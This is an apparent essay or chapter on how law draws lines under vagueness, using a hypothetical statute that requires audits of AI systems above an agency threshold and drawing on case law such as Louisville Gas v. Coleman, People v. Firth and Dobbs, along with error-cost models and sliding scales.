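Suppose that one system has more agency than another if it scores higher on most of three dimensions, autonomy, planning and impact. System X then has more agency than system Y because it scores higher on autonomy and impact, and Y has more than system Z because it scores higher on autonomy and planning. But Z has more than X because it scores higher on planning and impact. These comparisons form a cycle, so the rule can't rank the three systems.

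The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. With three or more candidates, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest conditions. The method must produce a group ranking whatever the individual rankings are. It must put one candidate above another if everyone does. It must rank any two candidates only by how people rank those two, and it must not let one person, a "dictator", decide the whole ranking. In a ranking of systems by agency, a dictator would be a single dimension that always determined the order.

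A judge is not counting votes, but she may have several principles that pull apart in the same way. Katz and Sandroni illustrate this with a sequence from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A population of 1,000 people live at one of two levels, very high or low. In case 1, one person is at the low level, in case 2 there are two, and so on until case 999, in which one person is very well off and everyone else is low. Inequality seems to be changing along the sequence, but Temkin finds reasonable arguments for four views of how:

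- It falls throughout, because being the only person left behind is the worst position. (A prison warden who suspends the privileges of one or two inmates seems more objectionable than one who does it to half the alphabet.)
- It rises throughout, because more and more people have a complaint.
- It rises to the midpoint and then falls, because a population with one exception is nearly uniform at either end.
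- It stays the same, because all these societies tolerate the same kind of inequality.

Each case differs from the next by one person. The cases are in order by the number of people at the low level, but there is no agreed ranking of them by inequality.

Ranking negligent acts raises the same problem. On a cost-benefit view, an act is negligent if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose one act has an expected harm of 100 and an expected benefit of 90, and another has an expected harm of 50 and an expected benefit of 10. The first is worse if we rank them by expected harm, but the second is much worse if we rank them by how far harm exceeds benefit (40 against 10).

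I doubt this explains as much about courts as Katz and Sandroni want it to. Judges often give graded answers where no good ordering exists. Endicott points out that a court sentencing someone for assault has to ask how serious the assault was, an exceptionally vague question, yet it still sets a prison term.

Katz and Sandroni also read the Hyde Park example as a circle, in which the thousand match both the six and the seven, although the seven beat the six. On Endicott's reading, there is a missing comparison rather than a match, so there is no circle. A missing comparison is less damaging because it leaves open how to treat some pairs, whereas a circle would make any graded scheme contradict itself.

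Katz and Sandroni also raise out-of-court settlements as an objection to their own argument. In *Bush v. Canfield*, an American case of 1818, a buyer had paid in advance for goods that never arrived, and the price had meanwhile fallen. In their simplified figures, the buyer wanted his $5,000 back, and the seller offered $2,000, which would have left the buyer as well off as delivery would have. The court sided with the buyer. Had the two settled out of court, they would probably have split the disputed $3,000 without ranking anything. Katz and Sandroni reply that settlements depend on what a judge would decide, so they can't supply a principle that the judge lacks. They leave a fuller answer for elsewhere.

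### Two systems and a cutoff of 5

The obvious way to avoid the voting puzzle is to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For example, an assessor might score two systems out of 10. One is a trading program that buys and sells without approval but plans only minutes ahead. The other is an advisory model that draws up detailed ten-year plans for people to carry out or ignore. A statute might then require audits for any system with an average score of 5 or more.

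| | Autonomy | Planning | Impact | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Advisory model | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

With equal weights, the trading program has to be audited and the advisory model does not. If planning counts for 0.6 and the other two for 0.2 each, the result reverses, even though the systems and the cutoff stay the same. The trading program then scores (0.2 × 9) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.2 × 7) = 4.4, and the advisory model scores (0.2 × 2) + (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.2.

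Arrow's proof doesn't apply to the average, because averaging treats points on different dimensions as interchangeable. Under the second set of weights, one point of planning is worth three points of autonomy. If the idea of agency doesn't determine any such ratio, the assessor has made this one up.

A defender of the statute can say that the rate comes from the law's purpose. If the audits exist to prevent sudden losses that nobody can stop, autonomy and impact should count most, and the trading program is the one to worry about. This reply works well even if the weights are inexact. If autonomy and impact equally share the weight not given to planning, the statute covers only the trading program when planning's weight is below about 0.43, both systems from there up to 0.5, and only the advisory model above 0.5. So a legislature confident that planning should have a weight below 0.4 knows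 to audit only the trading program.

But the score now measures a system's tendency to cause one kind of trouble, not how much agency it has. Endicott argues that the only way to make an unordered word precise is to replace it with one whose application is ordered, and the legislature has done this. The resulting scale is usable, but a law with another purpose would need another score, or a new argument for using this one.

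The defender can also point out that some comparisons need no weights. A program that scores 8, 8 and 8 ranks above a calculator that scores 0, 1 and 0 however the assessor weighs the dimensions, just as one job can be better than another in every way. So systems can be partially ordered by agency. The ordering is reliable when two systems are far apart, or when one has everything the other has and more. It fails for systems with different strengths, as products designed for different jobs often have.

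### Agency as a relation

The objections so far allow that agency is something a system has, even if agency has several parts. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, hold instead that agency is relational, in that people ascribe it to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. They call it "nonsensical" to say that a model's agency is increasing. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

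As evidence, they compare six definitions of agency from 1990s AI research with an account from linguistic anthropology that has two sides, *flexibility* and *accountability*. Flexibility covers controlling and designing one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons. All six definitions include control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any part of accountability. They also ask whether users of today's AI agents would blame one for a failure, or give it a present and expect one back. They think such questions still sound absurd, and that companies have a motive for calling their products agents, since blame might then shift from the company to the product.

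Some of this is clearly right. The same model can have very different agency profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* also says, so nobody could determine a system's agency from the model alone. But a property that depends on circumstances can still come in degrees. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on the Earth, and a scale can measure her weight in either place. Likewise, an assessor could score a model together with a particular set of tools and amount of supervision.

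Suppose everyone stopped calling the trading program an agent and started calling it a tool. It would still place the same orders without approval, and its owner could lose just as much money. If the program instead had to wait for a person to approve each order, the risk would change a good deal, even if everyone still called it an agent. Timaite and Castelle could answer that only the program's flexibility has changed, and that flexibility without accountability is not agency. That may be the better use of the word, but a legislature worried about unsupervised trades can regulate flexibility whether or not it counts as agency.

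They also grant that people increasingly ascribe agency to AI, so even on their account something increases. They favour "social licensing", under which society, partly through regulators, decides which machines to treat as accountable agents. Their example is driverless cars, for which California has both granted and withdrawn permission. A regulator who issues licences has to decide which systems qualify, including among systems that differ only slightly. The relational view is strongest on who should answer for the damage, because a high score for autonomy does not by itself shift any blame from the developer to the program.

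*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a related challenge from within AI research. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on four prior choices: where the system's boundary runs, what counts as its causing its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The boundary matters a lot in practice. If a human trader approves every order a program makes, the program alone has little autonomy, but a system that includes both the program and the trader has plenty.

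*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency only in the highest. That would give a minimum condition for being an agent but would not rank the systems that meet it. A statute can more easily fix the frame by definition, for example by drawing the boundary around the program and its tools and leaving out the people who supervise it. Traffic law does this for speed, which also depends on a frame of reference, by measuring it relative to the road.

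### Small steps without a single scale

None of this defeats the sorites argument, because the argument doesn't require a single ranking of all systems. An objector can hold the trading program's planning at 2 and its impact at 7, and increase the time it can run before it has to ask permission by one second at each step. The systems in that series differ only in how long they can run, so their order is clear. Endicott thinks such a series can be built for any vague word, even "nice", for instance by following how someone changes over time. A series can also vary several dimensions, starting at the calculator and adding a little autonomy at one step and a little planning at another, as long as no dimension ever decreases.

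The objector can't put every system in a single rising series. The trading program has more autonomy than the advisory model but does less planning, so any series containing both must lower one of these properties at some point. Engineers could turn the trading program into the advisory model by small steps, removing autonomy and impact as they add planning, but nobody could say whether a given step made the system more of an agent or less. Many different rising series lead from a calculator to a full agent, and the argument against a cutoff works on each of them.

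A threshold set on a combined score is harder to defend than one set on a single dimension. It still separates nearly identical systems, and it also draws complaints from developers whose systems are very different from each other. Whether or not its program is close to the line, the trading firm can argue that the legislature has overvalued autonomy and that the advisory model's developer should pay for audits instead. Pointing out that every line has to go somewhere does not answer this complaint, because the legislature needs reasons for its weights as well as for its cutoff.

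Lawmakers can avoid weighting the dimensions by setting a separate minimum for each. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents already in use, uses this method. To be included, a system must meet at least one of the index's criteria for impact and all of its criteria for agency, which include planning towards complex goals and acting directly on the world through tools.

Requiring a minimum score on every dimension or on at least one corresponds to the hiring committee's choice between three and ten. If the statute requires audits only for systems that score 5 or more on all three dimensions, it covers neither the trading program nor the advisory model. If a 5 on any dimension is enough, it covers both, and probably a chess engine too, because of its planning score. Neither rule requires ranking the systems in the middle, but the choice between them greatly affects who pays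 for audits. Each minimum is also a cutoff on an ordered scale, so a developer whose system just reaches 5 for planning can make the same complaint as before about the last small step.

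## What makes a line arbitrary and what can justify it

According to premise 4 of the argument against agency thresholds, an arbitrary cutoff cannot justify an obligation. But people call lines arbitrary for different reasons, and some are much more damaging than others.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

A legislature that sets the voting age at 18 can give reasons for having a minimum age and for putting it in the late teens. Those reasons rule out 8 and 40, but they don't favour 18 over 17 years and 11 months. Such a line is *arbitrary in position*, meaning that reasons place it within a range but not at a particular point.

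The imaginary law about AI on computers weighing at least 4.137 kilograms has a worse fault, because a computer's weight has nothing to do with the damage that the insurance would cover. The cutoff is *arbitrary without reason*, since no reason supports 4.137 or any figure near it, such as 5. A voting age of 40 is also arbitrary without reason. Age is relevant to voting, but the relevant reasons support a much lower line.

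Endicott (2014), in *Arbitrariness*, uses the word in roughly the second sense. He calls arbitrariness "a lack of reason" and describes arbitrary government as rule by the mere will of the rulers. A parliament that chooses 18 because it needs a number, and 18 is as good as any nearby number, hardly seems arbitrary in this sense.

The argument against agency thresholds works only if "arbitrary" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 relies on the fact that every cutoff separates systems that differ only slightly, which shows at most that every cutoff is arbitrary in position. Premise 4 is convincing about lines drawn without reason, since a duty with no reason behind it is a mere imposition. If "arbitrary" means arbitrary in position in both premises, nobody has yet given grounds to accept premise 4. If it means drawn without reason in both, premise 3 doesn't follow from the small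 differences between systems, because a legislature may have good reasons for putting a line in roughly that place.

So the argument fails as it stands, though an objector could repair it by showing that even a well-placed line wrongs the people just beyond it. Pointing out the ambiguity also doesn't show that any particular line has reasons behind it. The line's defenders have to establish that separately.

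Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, finds a similar range in court decisions. Where the considerations on each side have no common scale, he argues, a judge can reasonably decide either way, though the choice is in a sense arbitrary. He also argues that the authority of law can sometimes supply a conclusive reason where the options themselves supply none. This seems right about speed limits. Nothing favoured a limit of 65 miles per hour over 64 before the legislature chose it, but the choice gave drivers a new reason to stay below 65.

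The range's boundaries are vague too, but someone defending 18 doesn't have to say where the range begins, as long as 18 is well inside it on any sensible view.

### The five-year mortgage

In a tax case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a classic defence of lines that are arbitrary in position. Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage but exempted loans that fell due within five years. An unrecorded mortgage did not protect the lender against the borrower's other creditors, or against a buyer who didn't know about it, so recording was optional only in theory. A gas company paid under protest and sued. In *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four, holding that the exemption violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

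The majority pointed out that two loans could be identical except that one was payable in 60 months and the other in 59. It accepted that Kentucky could charge less for recording a shorter loan, since the recording was worth less, but not that the state could tax one borrower and give another the same privilege free.

Holmes's dissent takes up only a page, and its main argument goes roughly like this:

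1. A law that treats two extremes differently, such as childhood and maturity, needs a line somewhere between them.
2. No mathematical or logical method fixes the exact point.
3. So any point will seem arbitrary when we look at it by itself, because it might nearly as well be a little to one side.
4. So a court must accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

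The line's position is arbitrary (step 3), but a court can still reject a line that has no reason behind it (step 4). The argument also depends on the assumption that the extremes deserve different treatment, which Holmes had to defend separately. He thought Kentucky could reasonably tax large loans secured by negotiable bonds, which easily escaped other taxes, and exempt small loans to needy people who had mortgaged their houses. The length of the loan served as a proxy for this difference. Holmes admitted that the five-year cutoff might be open to some doubt, but he couldn't say it was wrong, and he thought a few exceptions would not make the law bad if it was right in most cases.

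The majority had a stronger argument than its comparison between 59 and 60 months. It thought that a loan's length affected only the value of recording it, which could justify varying the tax but not exempting anyone. If that is correct, Kentucky could not have exempted a one-year loan while taxing a twenty-year loan either. This objection is that the distinction itself lacks a reason, wherever the line is drawn. Holmes's remarks about childhood and maturity do not answer it, but his remarks about bonds and needy borrowers do if long loans really were mostly bonds.

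The majority also gives us a reason to question step 1. Kentucky could have let the tax rise with each month of the loan, so it didn't need a line at five years. Holmes's claim that there must be a line holds only if the consequence has to be all-or-nothing, or if a gradual consequence would work worse.

Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed cutoffs that the Court had upheld. One inspection law covered mines with six workers but not five. A fire law covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and another statute prohibited herding sheep within two miles of a house. An Illinois inheritance tax took 3 per cent of a $10,000 legacy but 4 per cent of the whole of a $10,001 legacy. An heir who was left $10,001 therefore kept $9,600.96, which was $99.04 less than the $9,700 kept by an heir who was left $10,000.

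The list shows that striking down every law with a sharp cutoff would have meant striking down a great many laws, but not that all of those laws were wise. Illinois could have avoided the odd result by applying the higher rate only to the part of a legacy above $10,000.

Holmes's conclusion is also about who gets to choose the line. Kerr's *Line-Drawing* (2020) gives the conventional American account, in which elected legislatures are largely free to adopt the rules they want, while judges have to derive theirs from accepted legal authorities. A judge can follow step 4 by leaving a five-year line alone, but step 4 doesn't help a legislator who is still deciding between four years and six.

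Holmes knew that judges draw lines as well, and White's *Holmes, Oliver Wendell, Jr. (1841–1935)* describes how he thought this happens. Two very different cases suggest a clear distinction. New cases then fall on each side, and the two groups grow closer together until a court draws an arbitrary line between them on grounds of policy. As a judge in Massachusetts, Holmes often avoided drawing such lines himself and left questions of degree to juries where he could.

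### Why a precise line

Even if the law needs a line, it may not need a precise one. Kentucky could have taxed "long-term" loans and left the courts to decide which loans qualified. The case for using a number therefore depends on the benefits of precision.

One justification for a precise line is that it gives people guidance. A borrower who wants to avoid the tax can ask for a 59-month term and be sure she won't owe it. If the law said only "long-term", she would have to guess how a court would rule.

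A number also limits what officials can do. An officer with a working speed gun can't fine a driver he dislikes for speeding at 50 in a 65 zone. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, gives the two standard reasons why American courts strike down vague criminal statutes. People deserve fair notice of what the law prohibits, and vague statutes give police, prosecutors, judges and juries power that belongs to the legislature.

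Precise rules can also make decisions cheaper. Police in the United States make more than 50,000 traffic stops on a typical day, as Kerr notes, so lawmakers can't design a separate rule for every driver. They can let officials tailor a general law to each case, but establishing the facts each time quickly becomes complicated and expensive. A blunt rule is easier to apply, though it will be over- and under-inclusive. Kaplow, writing on rules and standards, adds that working out a law's content in advance is more worthwhile when the law applies often.

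Finally, some lines help people coordinate. Everyone benefits if all the clerks in a court use the same filing deadline, and whether it is 4 p.m. or 5 p.m. matters much less. If each clerk chose a sensible deadline independently, lawyers would miss some of them. An arbitrary position is hardly a defect in this kind of line.

These benefits are reasons to have a precise line, but they don't depend on the exact number. The purpose of the law determines the range in which the line should fall. Together, the benefits and the purpose can justify choosing 18 without showing that 18 is better than 17 years and 11 months.

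### A speed law without a number

One evening in June 1956, a driver named Firth overtook a car on a two-lane road in Monroe County, New York, and seriously injured a girl who was cycling towards him. Some witnesses put his speed at 60 to 65 miles per hour. Prosecutors charged him under a general provision that prohibited any speed that would "endanger the life, limb or property of any person", and any speed too high for the driver to stop without injuring someone or damaging property. They did not charge him with reckless driving or with breaking a numerical speed limit.

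A justice of the peace fined Firth $50, a county judge reversed the conviction, and New York's highest court upheld the reversal. Judge Desmond's opinion for the court in *People v. Firth* (1957) objected to both halves of the provision. He wrote that the first half was meaningless because no motor vehicle speed is "incapable of endangering life, limb or property". The second half implied that a driver who failed to stop in time had been going too fast, whatever the circumstances.

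The legislature had meant to follow a state conference's recommendation, forwarded by the governor, to ban speeds greater than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions". But it enacted different wording, and the court refused to read the missing words into the statute.

The case supports having a usable test in a speed law, and a vague test without a number may be usable. Desmond left open whether the recommended wording would have been enforceable, and courts in most states had upheld similar laws, according to Taggart's *General Speed Statute Void for Vagueness* (1958). "Reasonable and prudent" is vague, but it has clear cases at both ends. The New York provision had a different problem. Taken literally, it covered practically everyone who drove, so it gave a careful driver no way to tell what to avoid.

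Taggart also saw the danger of giving officials too much freedom. The police could have used the provision against drivers when they could not prove a specific offence. He doubted that general speed laws were necessary, since New York still had exact speed limits and a law against reckless driving.

Courts haven't found a clear way to decide how vague is too vague. Taggart compared an Idaho decision that struck down a ban on driving in a way likely to endanger people with a Rhode Island decision that upheld a similar ban on reckless driving. Neither decision seemed unreasonable to him, and he thought such rulings came down to opinion. The much later *Vagueness as Impossibility* argues that, after more than a century of cases, the Supreme Court has no intelligible standard for identifying unconstitutionally vague statutes.

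A law can also combine a vague word with a number. The New York Appellate Digest reports a ruling on a city ordinance against "unnecessary noise" more than 50 feet from a motor vehicle on a public highway. The court upheld the ordinance after asking whether it gave ordinary people fair notice and officials clear standards for enforcement. The distance and the setting reduce, but don't eliminate, the room for argument over what is "unnecessary."

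### Endicott on precision and vagueness

Endicott thinks that either precision or vagueness can make a law arbitrary. A law against leaving a child under 12 home alone fits its purpose as imperfectly as a minimum driving age does, because the age cutoff requires officials to ignore reasons that plainly matter, such as how long the child was alone.

A law against "neglecting" a child avoids this if officials judge well, but officials who judge badly or hold a grudge can use the vague word to justify their decisions. Two courts could also treat the same behaviour differently without either being clearly wrong. The parents would then be subject to the will of whoever heard their case, which is what Endicott objects to in arbitrary government.

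Replacing a vague word with a number therefore exchanges one risk of arbitrariness for another. Lawmakers must decide whether precision or vagueness would have worse consequences, a problem Asgeirsson (2012) calls the "Lawmakers' Challenge" in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, which examines Endicott's essay "The Value of Vagueness". Endicott argues that vagueness is sometimes better because it lets courts work out the details in areas where they are competent to do so. Uncertainty about liability may also encourage people to avoid creating risks for others, or to agree by contract on who will bear a loss.

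Asgeirsson accepts part of this but thinks people overestimate the benefits. How people respond to uncertain liability depends heavily on circumstances, and he doubts that courts have any special expertise in the purposes of negligence or contract law. So a legislature takes a real risk when it leaves a term vague in the hope that judges will fill it in wisely.

Endicott also argues that precise rules can't regulate some kinds of behaviour at all, which would make vagueness a necessary means to a good end. Asgeirsson replies that vagueness is only a side effect. In his view, lawmakers need a word like "neglect" to take account of several factors with no common unit of measurement, and any word that does this will be vague. If he is right, a legislature has no reason to want borderline cases for their own sake, though it may have to accept them. That correction seems fair, but Endicott is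 still right that a number would be a bad substitute for "neglect".

### The cost of a misplaced line

How much harm does a legislature do by choosing slightly the wrong point? An illustrative model gives a rough answer. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that cases lie evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, with one case per unit. Regulating a case at point *x* averts harm of *x* and imposes a burden of 50. Regulation is therefore worth its cost above 50 and not below it. If the law regulates every case above a cutoff *c*, the total loss is the harm from the cases below the cutoff plus the burden on the cases above it:

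total loss = *c*²/2 + 50 × (100 − *c*)

The first term is the sum of the harms from 0 to *c*, which is the area of a triangle with base *c* and height *c*. The second term adds 50 for each regulated case.

| Cutoff | Harm not averted | Burden imposed | Total loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (regulate all) | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 45 | 1,012.5 | 2,750 | 3,762.5 | 12.5 |
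| 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 3,750 | 0 |
| 55 | 1,512.5 | 2,250 | 3,762.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 | 50 |
| 100 (regulate none) | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

The best cutoff, 50, saves 1,250 compared with regulating everyone or no one. A cutoff of 55 gives up 12.5 of that, or 1 per cent, and a cutoff of 60 gives up 4 per cent. A legislature that refused to draw any line because it couldn't show that 50 was better than 49 or 51 would lose a hundred times as much as one that missed the best cutoff by 5.

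The same pattern holds more generally. Suppose the cutoff is too high by a small distance *d*. The cases wrongly left unregulated are those between the right cutoff and the actual one. If the density of cases there is *f*, there are about *f* × *d* of them. Right at the best cutoff, a mistake costs nothing, because the harm averted equals the burden. Further along, the cost of each mistake grows at the rate at which harm rises, the slope *s*. It reaches *s* × *d* at the far end, so the average is half of that. Multiplying the number of mistakes by their average cost gives

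extra loss ≈ ½ × *f* × *s* × *d*²

A cutoff that is too low by *d* causes about the same loss. In the example, *f* and *s* are both 1, so a distance of 5 gives a loss of 25/2 = 12.5. Because the distance is squared, halving it cuts the loss to a quarter.

The sorites argument depends on small steps between cases, and those same small steps mean that a slightly misplaced line does little harm. If the cases differ gradually, which side a case falls on matters least for those closest to the right line.

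This depends on harm rising smoothly through the best cutoff. If harm jumped from 20 to 80 at that point, the first case wrongly left out would add a loss of 30, and the total loss would grow roughly in proportion to *d*. The loss can also be large if many cases fall near the line and harm rises steeply there. With ten times as many cases per unit and harm rising ten times as steeply, a mistake of 5 would produce a loss of 1,250.

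The model assumes that the scale measures the harm itself, not a proxy for it, and does so without error. It assumes that nobody reacts to the law, although a firm at 51 would have an obvious motive to redesign its product to score 49. It also assumes that everyone bears the same burden, and that we can add one person's burden to another person's harm as if both were sums of money. The model compares cutoffs only with one another and with having no line, so it doesn't show whether a gradual duty would be better still. And it is reassuring only about small mistakes. A legislature that has no idea where the right range lies could easily be wrong by 40, which means a loss of 800 in the example.

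### The equality objection

Adding up losses ignores who bears them. With the cutoff at 50, someone at 51 bears the full burden of 50 and someone at 49 bears none. Moving the line to 52 would change the total by only 2, but it would remove the whole burden from the person at 51. She has the same complaint as the developer whose system worked for 61 minutes, that the law ought to treat like cases alike. This objection doesn't depend on the ambiguity of "arbitrary", so it supports premise 4 better than the word itself does.

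A defender of the line can deny that the difference between the two neighbours has to justify the difference in their treatment. Both come under the same rule, and the reasons for having a precise rule in roughly that place apply equally to both. The defender need not claim that the person at 51 is much more dangerous than the person at 49, only that the line had to go somewhere and that nobody put it there to catch the person at 51.

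The reason for choosing a line also matters. If lawmakers had moved the line from 55 to 50 because a disliked competitor was at 52, she would have a much better complaint, even though 50 is within the range. Brandeis's dissent in the mortgage case quotes a similar test, under which a state has wide discretion over what to tax if it avoids "clear and hostile discrimination against particular persons or classes".

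Giving up precise lines wouldn't remove the inequality either, as the series of ever quieter concerts showed. It would only be harder to see, because no number would mark where it happens.

These replies explain why somebody has to be just above the line, but not why the consequences for that person should be so large. The heir to $10,001 can accept that tax rates must change somewhere and still ask why an extra dollar should cost her $99.04. Illinois could easily have avoided this, so "a line there must be" is a poor answer to her. The equality objection is strong where lawmakers had a workable way to make the consequence gradual and used a sudden jump anyway, but much weaker where the consequence can't sensibly come in degrees, as with a vote.

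People far from the line can have a more serious complaint. Grant discusses *Evans v. United Kingdom*, a case about a 1990 British law that let either partner in fertility treatment withdraw consent until doctors placed the embryo in the womb. Ms Evans and her partner separated after creating embryos, and he withdrew his consent. Surgeons had removed her ovaries because of pre-cancerous tumours, so the embryos were her last chance of having a genetically related child. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against her. The majority held that an absolute rule promoted legal certainty and avoided the inconsistency that would come from judges weighing, case by case, interests that have no common scale. The minority thought her interest outweighed his.

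Ms Evans complained that a rule suited to most couples fitted her circumstances very badly, not that the line should have been a day earlier or later. The error-cost model leaves out mistakes of this kind because it puts every case in which an error would be serious on the correct side of the line. Grant asks whether a clear rule is always the right answer and, if it was here, why courts weigh incommensurable interests in so many other cases. Everyone who uses the treatment benefits from certainty, but the harm from refusing an exception can fall almost entirely on one person.

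### Viability in *Dobbs*

A court can also reject a line because it thinks no principle supports it. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court barred states from prohibiting abortion before viability, when a fetus can survive outside the womb. Mississippi later banned most abortions after 15 weeks, about two months before viability. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court upheld the ban and overruled both decisions.

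The majority argued that viability depends on things that have nothing to do with the fetus. Viability was at about 28 weeks at the time of *Roe* and moved to 23 or 24 weeks as medicine improved. It also depends on the nearest hospital, so a fetus could be viable in a large city and stop being viable if the woman travelled somewhere remote. The majority also thought *Roe* had never explained why a state's interest in fetal life should become decisive at viability and not before.

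The majority claimed that viability is the wrong thing to measure, not that a fetus just before viability hardly differs from one just after it. It was calling the line arbitrary in the sense of lacking a reason. Evidence that a slightly misplaced line does little harm would not answer that objection.

Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented jointly. They defended the old rule as a balance between a woman's freedom and equality and the state's interest in fetal life, in which the woman's choice prevailed before viability and the state's interest could override it afterwards. They objected that the majority gave no weight to the woman's side and so allowed states to ban abortion from conception. *Casey* had already offered a reason for drawing the line at viability, which was that the fetus could from then on exist independently of the woman. Medical progress changes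 the date of viability, but that is no objection to the line if independent existence is what matters, and if it isn't, viability would be irrelevant even if its date never changed.

Chief Justice John Roberts voted to uphold the ban but did not join the majority opinion. He also wanted to abandon the viability line, but he would have replaced it with a rule that gives women a reasonable opportunity to choose. The majority replied that under his test the Court would soon have to judge a series of state laws with shorter and shorter deadlines, and that matters would stay unsettled until it did.

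The *Dobbs* majority never asked Mississippi why it had chosen 15 weeks rather than 14. It held that a state's abortion law needs only a rational basis, a test about as deferential as Holmes's, and it criticized *Roe* for reading like a statute. An exact line can therefore survive if a legislature drew it, but a court must show the legal basis for a line of its own.

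## Sliding scales, tiers and individual judgment instead of one cutoff

Illinois could have spared the heir to $10,001 her loss by taxing only the dollar above $10,000 at the higher rate. Similarly, a legislature that accepts premise 2, that a small difference in agency cannot justify a large difference in obligations, can make obligations increase gradually with agency.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

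Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a law *smooth* if a gradual change in the relevant facts produces a gradual change in the legal consequence. He calls it *bumpy* if a gradual change in the facts sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes a dramatic one. He compares a smooth law to a dimmer, where a small turn makes the room slightly brighter, and a bumpy law to an ordinary switch, which does nothing for most of its travel and then turns the light fully on.

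Some American states add to a drug dealer's sentence if the sale took place within 1,000 feet of a school. In Arkansas the addition can be ten years. A dealer 900 feet away faces the same addition as one 100 feet away, and a dealer 1,001 feet away faces none.

The distinction between smooth and bumpy laws is separate from the one between rules and standards. A flat $100 fine for speeding and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit both enforce a rule, but the first is bumpy and the second is fairly smooth. A ban on "unsafe" driving is a standard, but it is also bumpy if the fine is flat. Replacing a number with a vague word therefore doesn't reduce the jump in the penalty.

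Kolber argues that the main theories of punishment support smooth laws. If people should get the punishment they deserve, a slightly more blameworthy offender should get slightly more. Those who justify punishment by its good effects usually reach a similar result, since locking up a more dangerous person tends to prevent more harm. Under a bumpy law, courts must round the right sentence to the nearest one available, and this "rounding error" can amount to years in prison.

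Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that a misplaced line does little damage if the law is smooth. Suppose the speed limit is 60 miles per hour but should have been 62. A driver at 61 should owe nothing, but he pays $100 under the flat fine and only $10 under the sliding fine.

However, everyone who drives faster than 62 pays $20 too much under the sliding fine, but the right amount under the flat fine. Smoothing therefore replaces a few large errors with many small ones. This is clearly worthwhile if the large errors are decades in prison, but much less clearly so for a $100 fine.

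American accident law has largely moved from a single cutoff to a sliding scale. Many states used to follow contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was even slightly at fault could recover nothing. Most have since adopted comparative negligence, which in its pure form reduces compensation in proportion to the injured person's fault. If someone suffers $100,000 of harm and is 5 per cent to blame, she gets nothing under the old rule and $95,000 under the pure form of the new one. Some states use a modified form that pays only if the defendant is more than half responsible. This leaves a large jump, because a claimant who is 49 per cent to blame gets $51,000 and one who is 50 per cent to blame gets nothing.

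### One hundred women in order of height

Kolber asks the reader to imagine one hundred women lined up by height and to say where the tall ones begin. Nobody explains whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or tall enough for professional basketball. One person might pick out the tallest 10 per cent and another the tallest 40 per cent, and neither would have a reason to think the other wrong. Kolber calls placing a cutoff without knowing its purpose or consequences *line drawing in the dark*.

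He thinks jurors often do this. In many American states, a reckless killing can be either manslaughter or murder, depending on how reckless the killer was. A driver slightly over the alcohol limit who fails to stop completely and kills a pedestrian might be charged with manslaughter, while one at three times the limit who kills a pedestrian while speeding the wrong way down a road might be charged with murder. For cases in between, the jury has to decide whether the driver showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". That phrase implies that recklessness has degrees but doesn't specify which degree is enough.

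Courts could help by telling jurors what sentence each verdict carries, but they generally don't. If jurors knew that manslaughter meant up to ten years and murder meant eleven or more, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. The usual objection is that sentencing is the judge's job, and that jurors might acquit a guilty person to spare him a harsh sentence. Kolber replies that jurors who have to guess the sentence add noise to very high-stakes decisions.

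Judges also ignore consequences they could easily look up. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and federal law set a minimum sentence of thirty years for "using" such a weapon in a drug crime. The Supreme Court held that a trade was a use in the ordinary sense of the word. Kolber thinks that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question and that the Court should have considered whether a trade deserved thirty years.

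A legislator who asks when a chatbot becomes an agent before deciding what the developers of agents must do is in the same position as the jurors. Borrowing the answer from another statute would not help much. Kolber points out that two families may both "ground" their children, one for a day and the other for a month, and the shared word doesn't make the punishments comparable.

### Tiers, presumptions, safe harbours and discretion

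A sliding scale is one alternative to a single cutoff. The table applies several others to the bill that required audits for any system able to work for more than 60 minutes without human input.

| Device | What the developer of a 61-minute system faces |
|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 60 | The full duty to pay for audits |
| Tiers | The duty attached to the next tier up |
| Rebuttable presumption above 60 | The full duty, unless the developer proves that the system doesn't need audits |
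| Safe harbour up to 60 | No guaranteed exemption, but no audits unless a regulator shows the need for them |
| Individual assessment | Whatever the regulator decides after examining the system |
| Discretionary band from 45 to 75 | An examination, which systems outside the band avoid |

*Tiers* make the jump smaller. For one sexual offence against children, California judges can choose a sentence of three, six or eight years. This allows more precision than a single fixed term, though Kolber sees little reason to exclude the years in between.

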